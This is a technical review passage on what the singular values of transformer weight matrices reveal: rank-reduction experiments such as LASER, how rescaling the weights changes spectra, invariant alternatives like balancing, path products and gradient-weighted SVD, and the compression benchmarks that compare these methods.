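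To see what the removed modes contribute, Sharma and colleagues also tried keeping only those smaller modes. On questions that GPT-J had answered correctly only after LASER, it then often gave either a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when asked for someone's native language, or a common word such as "the". The researchers suggest that the small modes hold answers that conflict with the correct one. The facts that LASER helped GPT-J get right tended to be rare in its training data.

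Two of their other results make it less clear that the size of the modes explains the gains. Zeroing the smallest individual weights in late MLP layers similarly improved accuracy on CounterFact, without any SVD. Removing a layer completely was sometimes better than leaving it alone, though worse than keeping its top modes. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening certain late layers, whichever part of the spectrum one removes.

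Because the search selected the matrix whose reduction helped most, the results show that most modes of some matrices are dispensable for some tasks, but not that small modes are dispensable everywhere. For RoBERTa, the best change usually kept 40 to 90 percent of the modes. Instead of searching, *Compress to Impress* (2025) uses 100 examples to calculate how sensitive the loss is to each singular value. That sensitivity also depends on scale, because multiplying a matrix by c, with a compensating change elsewhere, divides the sensitivity by c.

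Sharma and colleagues mention the weights of the normalization layers only in passing and never mention folding. In GPT-J, the MLP input matrix comes directly after a LayerNorm, so its largest 40 modes depend on how the file divides scale between the gains and the matrix. All eight of the best changes to GPT-J were to input matrices. They describe Llama-2's MLP as having one input matrix and one output matrix, but don't say whether the input matrix is W_gate or W_up. This matters because rescaling the hidden units can change the modes of W_up but not those of W_gate.

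### Removing each part of the spectrum in turn

LASER removes only the smallest singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removed each part of the spectrum separately. They sorted the singular values of every matrix into ten equal groups, or deciles. For each test, they chose one type of matrix, such as the query matrices, zeroed one decile in all the layers of Pythia-410M, and measured the perplexity on text from books.

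Removing the largest decile of singular values raised perplexity considerably for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the removed singular values got smaller. The attention output matrices were less sensitive overall. But in the two MLP matrices, removing the smallest decile raised perplexity more than removing deciles from the middle.

Staats and colleagues explain the exception by comparing each spectrum with that of a random matrix. The singular values of a large random matrix have a sharp upper edge and, if the matrix isn't square, a lower edge above zero. Pythia's MLP matrices are four times as long in one dimension as in the other, so a random matrix of the same shape has edges at 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5 and 1 + √(1/4) = 1.5 times a common scale. After training, some of the MLP matrices' singular values lay above the upper edge and others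 below the lower one. A square random matrix already has singular values close to zero, so none in a square weight matrix can stand out by being too small.

They then compared the modes with the activations. They measured how closely each mode's input direction matched each of the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs, and took the best match as the mode's score, with 1 for a perfect match. In one MLP input matrix of BERT, the modes beyond either edge scored above 0.5, while those in between scored much lower. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would score only about 0.12.

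Such a match explains how a mode with a small singular value can be important, since a strong input along the mode's direction can make up for the small value. Training may even have reduced the singular value because that input was so strong, but deleting the mode is a much larger change than reducing its singular value.

In Pythia, the largest modes of every type of matrix already lined up with the activations after 1,000 training steps. In the MLP output matrix of a middle layer, the smallest modes lined up with them only late in training.

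*Small Singular Values Matter* reports in the abstract of its NeurIPS 2025 version that zeroing the singular values outside the random range raised perplexity far more than zeroing those within it. It also reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest decile of singular values can be the third most influential.

A matrix whose spectrum looks random can still be important. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained a small image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. It reached 46 percent accuracy, compared with 53.5 percent for a fully trained version. When they removed modes that made up 80 percent of the sum of the singular values in those two layers, the fully trained network still reached 50 percent, while the frozen one fell to random guessing. Its later layers had learned to rely on the outputs of the frozen layers, even though those layers had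 learned nothing.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues also tried to explain why Hsu and colleagues had found the smallest singular values of BERT important while Sharma and colleagues had gained accuracy by removing small ones. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed one decile of singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest decile before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the error bars of five runs, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. Removing the largest decile brought accuracy close to random guessing in both cases.

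They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small modes, and that removing these from a finished model could undo its alignment, the training that makes it follow its developers' intentions. The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion, because fine-tuning can repair the damage if the small modes are removed beforehand, but not if they are removed afterwards. The difference in accuracy would therefore appear even if fine-tuning had stored nothing new in those modes. The small modes of Pythia's MLP matrices also mattered without any fine-tuning, and neither experiment tested alignment.

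LASER also usually changed one matrix, chosen because changing it helped, whereas Staats and colleagues changed nearly all of the matrices in their BERT experiment. That difference alone could account for much of the disagreement.

The February 2025 preprint of their study does not mention normalization gains or folding. The gains affect both the weights and the activations it compares, because changing W to W · diag(s) also changes the matrix's inputs from x to x/s, which changes the inputs' main directions of variation.

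### Restoring directions after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues asked which part of the SVD contains the changes that fine-tuning makes. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game where the player combines four cards into an expression equal to 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. They then tested the models on a version where these cards count as 11, 12 and 13.

Llama's success rate on the changed game peaked at 17.5 percent early in fine-tuning and fell to 9.0 percent as it continued. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, then raised it to 15.4 percent. Qwen's rate fell from 19.7 to 17.1 percent and then returned to 19.7. These rates all correspond to whole numbers of games out of 234. If the test had 234 games, Qwen's decline and recovery would each amount to only six games.

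In the first attention layer of Llama, the singular values of the query, key and value matrices changed by only 0.005 at most at either stage, with no pattern. The singular directions moved much more. In an MLP matrix, the angles between old and new directions were about 25 to 30 degrees for the leading modes and approached 90 degrees for the smallest.

Jin and colleagues then restored the pretrained directions in the fine-tuned weights but kept the fine-tuned singular values. Restoring the directions of the top 20 percent of modes, or all the directions in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80 percent of the performance on the changed game. In the opposite test, they reset the directions in the models trained with reinforcement learning to what they were before that training. Llama's success rate fell from 16.2 to 10.6 percent, and Qwen's from 19.8 to 19.0 percent.

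These tests show that the changes in direction matter for this game, but they provide little evidence about whether the singular values matter. If fine-tuning barely changes the singular values, restoring all of a matrix's directions almost restores the pretrained matrix, so the experiment mostly undoes fine-tuning in selected layers or modes. A working note in the August 2025 draft reports that restoring the singular values alone changed nothing, as one would expect when they had hardly moved.

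Almost any small change to the weights would produce the same pattern. Let ΔW be a small change to an n × n matrix. To first order, each singular value σᵢ changes by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, while the other n² − n numbers, uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ with i ≠ j, only rotate the directions. If ΔW has no special relation to the modes, on average 1/n of its squared size goes into changing the singular values. For a query matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 0.02 percent. Large angles among the small modes are also unsurprising, because a slight change can thoroughly mix modes with nearly equal singular values.

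Jin and colleagues offer another explanation for the loss of performance in an appendix. If two matrices follow one another directly, rotating the output of the first and undoing the rotation in the second leaves the function and both matrices' singular values unchanged. They suggest that fine-tuning drifts along such rotations. But a rotation that preserves the function cannot have caused that loss. They also apply the argument to W_up and W_down, where it fails because the gate multiplies each hidden unit separately and a rotation would mix the units.

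The draft does not mention gains when describing the decompositions. This matters less when comparing the same model before and after training, as long as training hardly changed the gains. It could still affect which directions count as the top 20 percent.

### Which results carry over to equivalent weights

The architecture determines how much the result of each removal test depends on the stored weights. The table lists the exact rescalings that can change which modes a test removes. It omits rotations of the stream and factors that scale a whole matrix.

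| Matrix | GPT-J and Pythia | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input | Gains, and constants along rows after folding | Gains for W_gate; gains and hidden-unit factors for W_up |
| MLP output | Only a part along the all-ones direction | Hidden-unit factors |
| Query and key | Gains, constants along rows, and changes inside each head | Gains and changes inside each head |
| Value | Gains, constants along rows, and an invertible M for each head | Gains and an invertible M for each head or group |
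| Attention output | An invertible M for each head, and a part along the all-ones direction | An invertible M for each head or group |

The most reliable of these results is for Pythia's MLP output matrices, where the smallest decile of singular values mattered more than the middle deciles. Pythia uses GELU, which allows no exact rescaling of the hidden units, and the matrix writes to the residual stream, so no LayerNorm gain comes directly before it. LayerNorm removes anything the matrix adds along the all-ones direction, but changing that part shifts the rest of the spectrum by at most one place. Exact rescaling therefore cannot explain why the small modes mattered.

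The contrast between Pythia's attention value and output matrices is much less secure. Staats and colleagues interpret the large outliers in the value matrices as a sign of learning, and the nearly random spectra of the output matrices as a sign that those matrices learned less. Choosing a different M for each head would give a model that computes the same function but has large outliers in the output matrices. Removing the top decile of singular values from those matrices would delete different modes and could do much more damage.

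Even so, the removal tests support a limited use of singular value size as a guide to importance. In the stored weights of BERT and Pythia, the largest tenth of the singular values mattered most, and in Pythia's query, key and value matrices, importance declined with size. But small modes also mattered where their input directions matched the main directions of the activations. Methods that weight modes by their inputs, such as whitening, can catch many of these cases.

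None of the three papers describes repeating its test on an equivalent set of weights. For Pythia, the easiest way to do this would be to fold the gains, center the reading matrices, and remove the same deciles again. If removing each decile did about as much damage as before, the original result would not depend on how the file stores the gains. The attention matrices would need a further test with a random M in each head.

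## Choosing a quantity that rescaling cannot change

There are three ways to avoid reporting different spectra for equivalent networks. The first is to rescale every network to an agreed standard before computing the SVD. The second is to replace singular values with products of weights along whole paths through the network, where the rescaling factors cancel. The third is to weight each matrix by its inputs and by how sensitive the loss is to its outputs, then take the singular values of the weighted matrix.

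### Agreeing on a standard scale

Folding settles the scale of the gains. For hidden ReLU units, the usual standard is balanced weights. One multiplies each unit's incoming weights and bias by

a = √(outgoing norm / incoming norm)

and divides its outgoing weights by a, which makes the two norms equal.

The result is the same whichever hidden-unit rescaling of the network one starts from. If someone has already multiplied a unit's incoming weights by k, the formula gives a/k instead of a, which cancels the k. For example, the equivalent networks with W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], W₂ = (1, −1) and with W₁ = [[20, 10], [1, 2]], W₂ = (0.1, −1) both become W₁ = [[1.34, 0.67], [0.67, 1.34]], W₂ = (1.50, −1.50). The singular values of this W₁ are about 2.01 and 0.67.

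In a deeper network, balancing one layer changes the incoming norms of the next, so the layers have to be balanced repeatedly. Each step lowers the sum of the squared weights or leaves it unchanged, and the factors eventually converge.

Terin also built balancing into training by adding a penalty on the squared difference between the logarithms of each unit's two norms. In a network with 20 hidden units fitted to a noisy curve, a weak penalty left the validation error almost unchanged, at 0.516 compared with 0.517 without it. A penalty ten times as strong raised the error to 0.63. At a high learning rate, training remained stable only with a penalty, though the error was higher than at lower learning rates. The penalty is unnecessary for a finished network, because the formula balances the weights without changing the function.

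Balancing a transformer requires more decisions. In a Llama-type model, one can balance each row of W_up against the matching column of W_down, but the result depends on the scale of the residual stream. Multiplying everything that writes to the stream by 100 multiplies every balanced W_up by 10. One must therefore fix the stream's scale first, for instance by setting the embedding matrix's Frobenius norm to one. For each attention head, one uses the balanced factorization of its value-output product. GPT-2's hidden units need no balancing, because with GELU they cannot be rescaled without changing the network's function.

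A standard for scaling the weights makes results reproducible, but the spectrum still depends on the standard. The table shows three reasonable standards for the network with outputs 3 · ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂).

| Standard | W₁ | W₂ | Ratio of singular values in W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incoming and outgoing norms | diag(1.73, 1) | diag(1.73, 1) | 1.73 |
| Incoming norms of 1 | diag(1, 1) | diag(3, 1) | 1 |
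| Outgoing norms of 1 | diag(3, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 3 |

Whether a unit is "balanced" depends on whether its incoming norm includes the bias. Terin leaves the bias out, but it counts when weight decay also acts on biases. A unit with incoming weights of norm 3, a bias of 4 and outgoing weights of norm 3 is balanced if the bias is left out. If the bias is included, the incoming norm is 5 and a is about 0.77.

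Kim tested whether balancing stops rescaling from changing how attention heads rank by gradient size. In each of 66 tests, Kim rescaled the heads in one layer of a language classifier and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. In the median test, only one of the three stayed the same. When Kim balanced the paired matrices first, all three stayed the same in every test.

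A ranking is not necessarily useful just because it is the same for the original and rescaled models, as Kim also points out. In the earlier ELECTRA example, the heads whose removal left the model close to guessing were chosen using the weights as trained. Balancing made both models lose the same heads, but those heads could still be a bad choice.

### Multiplying weights along paths

A path through a ReLU network starts at an input or a bias, passes through one unit in each later layer, and ends at an output. Rescaling cannot change the product of the weights along a path, because it multiplies the weight into a unit by some factor and divides the weight out of that unit by the same factor. The list of these products for all paths is called the path-lifting of the network.

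The network with W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], W₂ = (1, −1) and no biases has two hidden units and four paths.

| Path | Original weights | After rescaling by diag(10, 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → unit 1 → output | 2 · 1 | 20 · 0.1 | 2 |
| x₂ → unit 1 → output | 1 · 1 | 10 · 0.1 | 1 |
| x₁ → unit 2 → output | 1 · (−1) | 1 · (−1) | −1 |
| x₂ → unit 2 → output | 2 · (−1) | 2 · (−1) | −2 |

Each path through an active unit contributes its product times its input, and the output is the sum of these contributions. For the input (1, −1), unit 1 receives 1 and is active, while unit 2 receives −1 and is inactive, so the output is 2 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 1.

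The products do not quite determine the function, because they leave out which inputs activate a unit. With one hidden unit, the weights (1, 6) and (−1, −6) have the same product, 6, but the first network responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones. Determining the function therefore also requires the signs of the weights.

The main drawback is the number of paths. A network with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs has four billion, even without biases. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) put the number for ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, at about 10⁵³. That is too many to list, but some summaries are easy to compute. With one hidden layer and no biases, the sum of the squared path products through a unit equals the squared product of its incoming and outgoing norms. This sum gives each unit a size that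 rescaling doesn't change.

Kim's path-normalized score uses the same cancellation. It multiplies the norm of each block of weights by the norm of that block's gradient. Rescaling multiplies one norm and divides the other by the same factor, so their product does not change. The score selected the same top three heads in all 66 tests.

Path products describe routes from inputs to outputs rather than the modes of one matrix, so they cannot fix a claim about a singular value. They also don't measure how often a path is active or whether other paths cancel it. The method requires ReLU or a similar activation function. In a gated MLP, one can still multiply the weights in W_up and W_down, using the gate's output in place of ReLU's on-off switch, but GPT-2's GELU units have no such decomposition.

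Lebeurrier and colleagues use paths to choose a good scale for training. Gradient descent changes the path products at speeds that depend on how the weights are scaled, and a matrix called the path kernel describes those speeds. Their method picks the rescaling that brings this matrix closest to a multiple of the identity. When they applied it only to the starting weights, the network reached the same accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer epochs.

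The method thus gives another standard scale, which need not match the balanced one. For one hidden unit with a bias of zero, the path kernel is diag(w₁² + w₂², w₂²). At the balanced weights (2.45, 2.45) it is diag(12, 6). At (1, 6) it is diag(37, 36), whose entries are much closer to equal. Which weights the method selects depends on how distance from the identity is measured. Lebeurrier and colleagues report that several common criteria, such as the smallest weight norm and the smallest gradient norm, select the same scale in toy examples but not in larger models.

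### Weighting a matrix by its inputs and gradients

The third option keeps the idea of a spectrum for each matrix. Let x be a layer's input, y = Wx its output, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Averaging over sample data gives two matrices:

C = average of xxᵀ, G = average of ggᵀ.

C describes how much of the input lies along each direction, and G describes how sensitive the loss is to each output direction. The weighted singular values are the singular values of G^½WC^½, where G^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is G. Their squares are the eigenvalues of G^½WCWᵀG^½. These are also the eigenvalues of GWCWᵀ, because moving the last factor of a product of square matrices to the front doesn't change its eigenvalues.

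Suppose a function-preserving rescaling changes the layer's inputs from x to Ax and its outputs from y to By, where A and B are fixed invertible matrices. The weights must then change from W to BWA⁻¹, and C changes to ACAᵀ. A small change in the output must have the same effect on the loss as before, so g changes to B⁻ᵀg and G to B⁻ᵀGB⁻¹. Substituting all three gives

GWCWᵀ → (B⁻ᵀGB⁻¹)(BWA⁻¹)(ACAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀWᵀBᵀ) = B⁻ᵀ(GWCWᵀ)Bᵀ.

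Multiplying by B⁻ᵀ on the left and its inverse Bᵀ on the right preserves eigenvalues, so the weighted singular values stay the same.

The proof covers the rescalings from the earlier sections. For hidden units, B is the diagonal matrix D when the weight matrix comes before the units, and A is D when it comes after them. For gains, A is diagonal. For a head's value matrix, B is the arbitrary matrix M. The constants that LayerNorm allows us to add to each row also do not change the quantity, because the inputs have no component in the direction those constants affect.

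We can check this on a network that applies W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and then W₂ = I, with no activation function in between. The inputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1, so C = I. The loss is half the squared error, and the targets are the network's outputs plus independent noise with variance 1. The gradient at each output is minus the noise, so G = I for the outputs of W₁, and the weighted singular values of W₁ are 3 and 1.

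Rescaling by diag(10, 1) gives W₁ = [[20, 10], [1, 2]] and W₂ = diag(0.1, 1). The gradient at the first hidden unit is now a tenth of what it was, so G = diag(1/100, 1) and

G^½W₁ = diag(0.1, 1) · [[20, 10], [1, 2]] = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The weighted singular values are again 3 and 1, while the plain ones have changed to 22.4 and 1.34.

Weighting also accounts for output directions that later layers ignore. In the earlier example, W₂ = (1, −1) takes the difference of the two outputs of W₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], so G is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] and the weighted singular values are √2 and 0. The mode with a plain singular value of 3 has a weighted value of 0 because W₂ cancels it.

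Whitening, the correction described at the start, uses only C. In the rescaled example, C is the identity, so whitening leaves the singular values at 22.4 and 1.34. How much this matters depends on the matrix:

| Matrix in a Llama-type model | What weighting by C alone leaves arbitrary |
|---|---|
| W_gate | Nothing |
| W_up | A factor for each hidden unit |
| Query and key | A factor for each pair of entries |
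| Value | An invertible M for each head or group |
| MLP output and attention output | One factor shared by everything that writes to the stream |

The full weighting requires a sample of data, a backward pass to compute the gradients, and two extra matrices for each weight matrix. In LLaMA-2 7B, each MLP matrix connects 4,096 channels to 11,008 hidden units, so its C and G together have about 138 million entries, three times as many as the weight matrix itself.

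Practical versions are often not exactly invariant. If C or G has eigenvalues near zero, undoing the weighting is numerically unstable. A common fix is to add a small multiple of the identity, but this multiple does not rescale with the rest of the matrix. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of G in the example leaves the original network's weighted singular values at about 3.01 and 1.00 but moves those of the rescaled network to 3.70 and 1.15. *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* (Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix that enlarges each diagonal entry by the same percentage. This preserves invariance under per-unit and per-channel rescaling, but not under rotation.

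### From weighted singular values to loss

Half the square of a weighted singular value estimates how much the loss rises when one removes that mode. Let E be the part of W that one removes, so the layer's output changes by δ = −Ex. For a small change, the loss changes by about

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. Three further assumptions lead from here to the singular values:

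1. The network is at a minimum of the loss on the sample data. The average of gxᵀ, which is the gradient with respect to W, is then zero, so the first term averages to zero.
2. The average curvature equals G. This is a good approximation if the model's predicted probabilities match the data and the later layers respond almost linearly.
3. The size of the inputs is unrelated to the sensitivity of the loss, so one can average xxᵀ and ggᵀ separately.

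The expected increase is then ½‖G^½EC^½‖², where the norm is Frobenius. If E is the part of W that corresponds to one weighted mode with singular value s, the expected increase equals ½s².

In the example with noisy targets, all the assumptions hold, and the estimates are exact. In both the original and the rescaled network, removing the top weighted mode raises the average loss by 4.5, and removing the other raises it by 0.5. Keeping only the top plain mode of the rescaled matrix raises the loss by 0.89, while keeping only the top weighted mode raises it by 0.5, the smallest increase possible with a single mode.

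Compression papers vary the derivation. *GA-SVD* (2026) drops the first-order term and averages the gradients over the tokens that the model generates. *IO-SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the compressed model's predictions move from the original model's. This distance is zero, its minimum, before compression, so the first-order term vanishes even if training stopped early. This version of G measures changes in behaviour, so it is useful for studying what a mode does rather than whether the model needs it for a low loss.

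The second assumption can fail badly when the model is confident. Suppose the model gives one of two tokens a probability of 99.9 percent, and removing a mode makes them equally likely. On the scale that Abbasi and colleagues use, the quadratic formula gives an estimated change of 0.024, but the real change is 0.69. The estimate is too low because the curvature is tiny at the starting point and becomes much larger as the mode is removed.

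### Results from compression

Compression tests these ideas directly, because methods that weight the matrix differently can produce models of equal size. SVD-LLM weights by C. ASVD uses a simpler weight for each input channel, based on the size of that channel's activations. FWSVD (Hsu et al., 2022) weights one side of the matrix with a diagonal matrix built from squared gradients. IO-SVD weights both sides.

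Abbasi and colleagues removed 20 percent of the parameters from three language models and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles.

| Method | OPT-6.7B | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 10.86 | 6.78 | 5.09 |
| Plain SVD | 66,275 | 18,644 | 946 |
| FWSVD | 14,559 | 2,758 | 15.98 |
| ASVD | 82.00 | 16.23 | 6.74 |
| SVD-LLM | 16.04 | 8.41 | 6.43 |
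| IO-SVD | 11.10 | 7.36 | 5.60 |

Plain SVD does so much damage partly because a 20 percent saving requires removing 60 percent of a square matrix's modes. Such a matrix with n rows has n² entries, while storing k modes takes 2nk numbers, so k can be at most 0.4n. Still, every method had the same budget, and ranking by plain singular values did by far the worst.

IO-SVD also removes different numbers of modes from different matrices, which explains part of its advantage. Abbasi and colleagues therefore compared weightings on LLaMA-7B with the same saving in every layer:

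| Parameters removed | Weighting by C alone | Weighting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.95 | 7.31 |
| 40% | 13.11 | 11.20 |
| 60% | 53.74 | 32.09 |

Most of the improvement over plain SVD therefore comes from knowing the inputs, and knowing the output side adds a smaller improvement that grows with compression. This fits the argument in *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) that a small error in a layer's output is desirable but does not directly measure the effect on the loss.

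Weighting does not always help. Chekalina and colleagues compressed BERT by 23 percent and averaged its scores on a set of language tasks. Plain SVD scored 0.65, while ASVD, which weights by a rough measure of activations, scored 0.51. FWSVD scored 0.68, and their own two-sided method, GFWSVD, scored 0.75.

Two-sided weighting also depends on good estimates of G and C. Chekalina and colleagues used GFWSVD to remove 20 percent of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B and got a perplexity of 22.6, compared with 145 for ASVD. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search*, Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) reran GFWSVD on Llama 3 8B, removed only 10 percent of the parameters, and got a perplexity of 2,570. They used 256 text samples instead of 9,600 and compressed all layers equally, whereas Chekalina and colleagues compressed sensitive layers less.

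Thoma and colleagues attribute the collapse to estimating the weighting from whole-sequence gradients, which gives few data points. Their alternative, KFAC-SVD, averages xxᵀ and ggᵀ over individual tokens, as in the definitions above, so the same 256 samples give about 520,000 data points. When 30 percent of Llama 3 8B's parameters were removed, the model's perplexity was 16.2 with KFAC-SVD and 34.6 with SVD-LLM.

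### Data, rare inputs and interacting modes

Weighted singular values depend on both the network and a dataset. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026) says that whitening finds the important directions "with respect to the observed input distribution". Thoma and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B show how much the data can matter. All the methods used WikiText-2 to compute their weights. The table gives the perplexity on three collections of text after 10 percent of the parameters were removed.

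| Method | WikiText-2 | C4 (web pages) | Penn Treebank (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 5.25 | 8.10 | 27.72 |
| FWSVD | 9.47 | 13.75 | 58.35 |
| ASVD | 9.14 | 13.41 | 49.13 |
| SVD-LLM | 6.46 | 15.07 | 66.12 |
| KFAC-SVD | 6.17 | 12.79 | 44.91 |

SVD-LLM did much better than ASVD and FWSVD on the text collection that supplied its weights but worse than both on the other two, possibly because a full matrix C fits the sample more closely than a single number per channel does. In Llama 3 8B, however, SVD-LLM beat both on all three collections.

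A narrow dataset is sometimes the right choice. In *On-Device Large Language Models for Sequential Recommendation*, Xia, Yin and Culpepper (2026) computed C from sequences of users' past choices because they needed the compressed model only for recommendations. A claim that a mode is important should name the data used to compute C.

Rare inputs contribute little to an average, even if the model fails completely without the mode that handles them. Averaging xxᵀ and ggᵀ separately makes this worse. Suppose a mode has a plain singular value of 1, its input is 1 on one percent of tokens and 0 otherwise, and the loss is sensitive to its output only on those tokens, where g² = 1. The average of x²g² is 0.01, but the product of the separate averages is 0.0001, so the formula underestimates the mode's importance by a factor of 100. To find such modes, one has to compute these averages on data where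 the rare case is common, or remove the mode and test the model on the rare inputs alone.

Weighted modes in different matrices can also interact, so the estimated effects of removing them may not add up as they do within one matrix. If an attention head's value-output product is diag(3, 1), removing the top mode from W_V already deletes everything the top mode of W_O would have passed on. Removing both has no more effect than removing one, but the sum of the two estimates counts that effect twice. The sum can also be too small, because errors can grow as they pass through later layers.

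Thoma and colleagues found that comparing layers was harder than ranking modes within one. They removed 40 percent of the parameters of Llama 3 8B, using each matrix's share of the total squared weighted singular values to decide how many of its modes to remove. This gave a perplexity of 65.7, compared with 34.0 when they compressed every matrix equally. Perplexity fell to 27.6 when they measured the damage from compressing each matrix separately and used it to scale that matrix's estimates. Adding a penalty on errors in early layers reduced it to 16.1.

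This was not a fair test of the ½s² formula, because dividing by each matrix's total discards the absolute sizes that the formula depends on. But it does show that it is useful to check the estimates against a few real removals. *LACE-SVD* (2026) likewise measures how much compressing each layer raises the loss, then corrects the matrices that write to the residual stream for errors accumulated in earlier layers.
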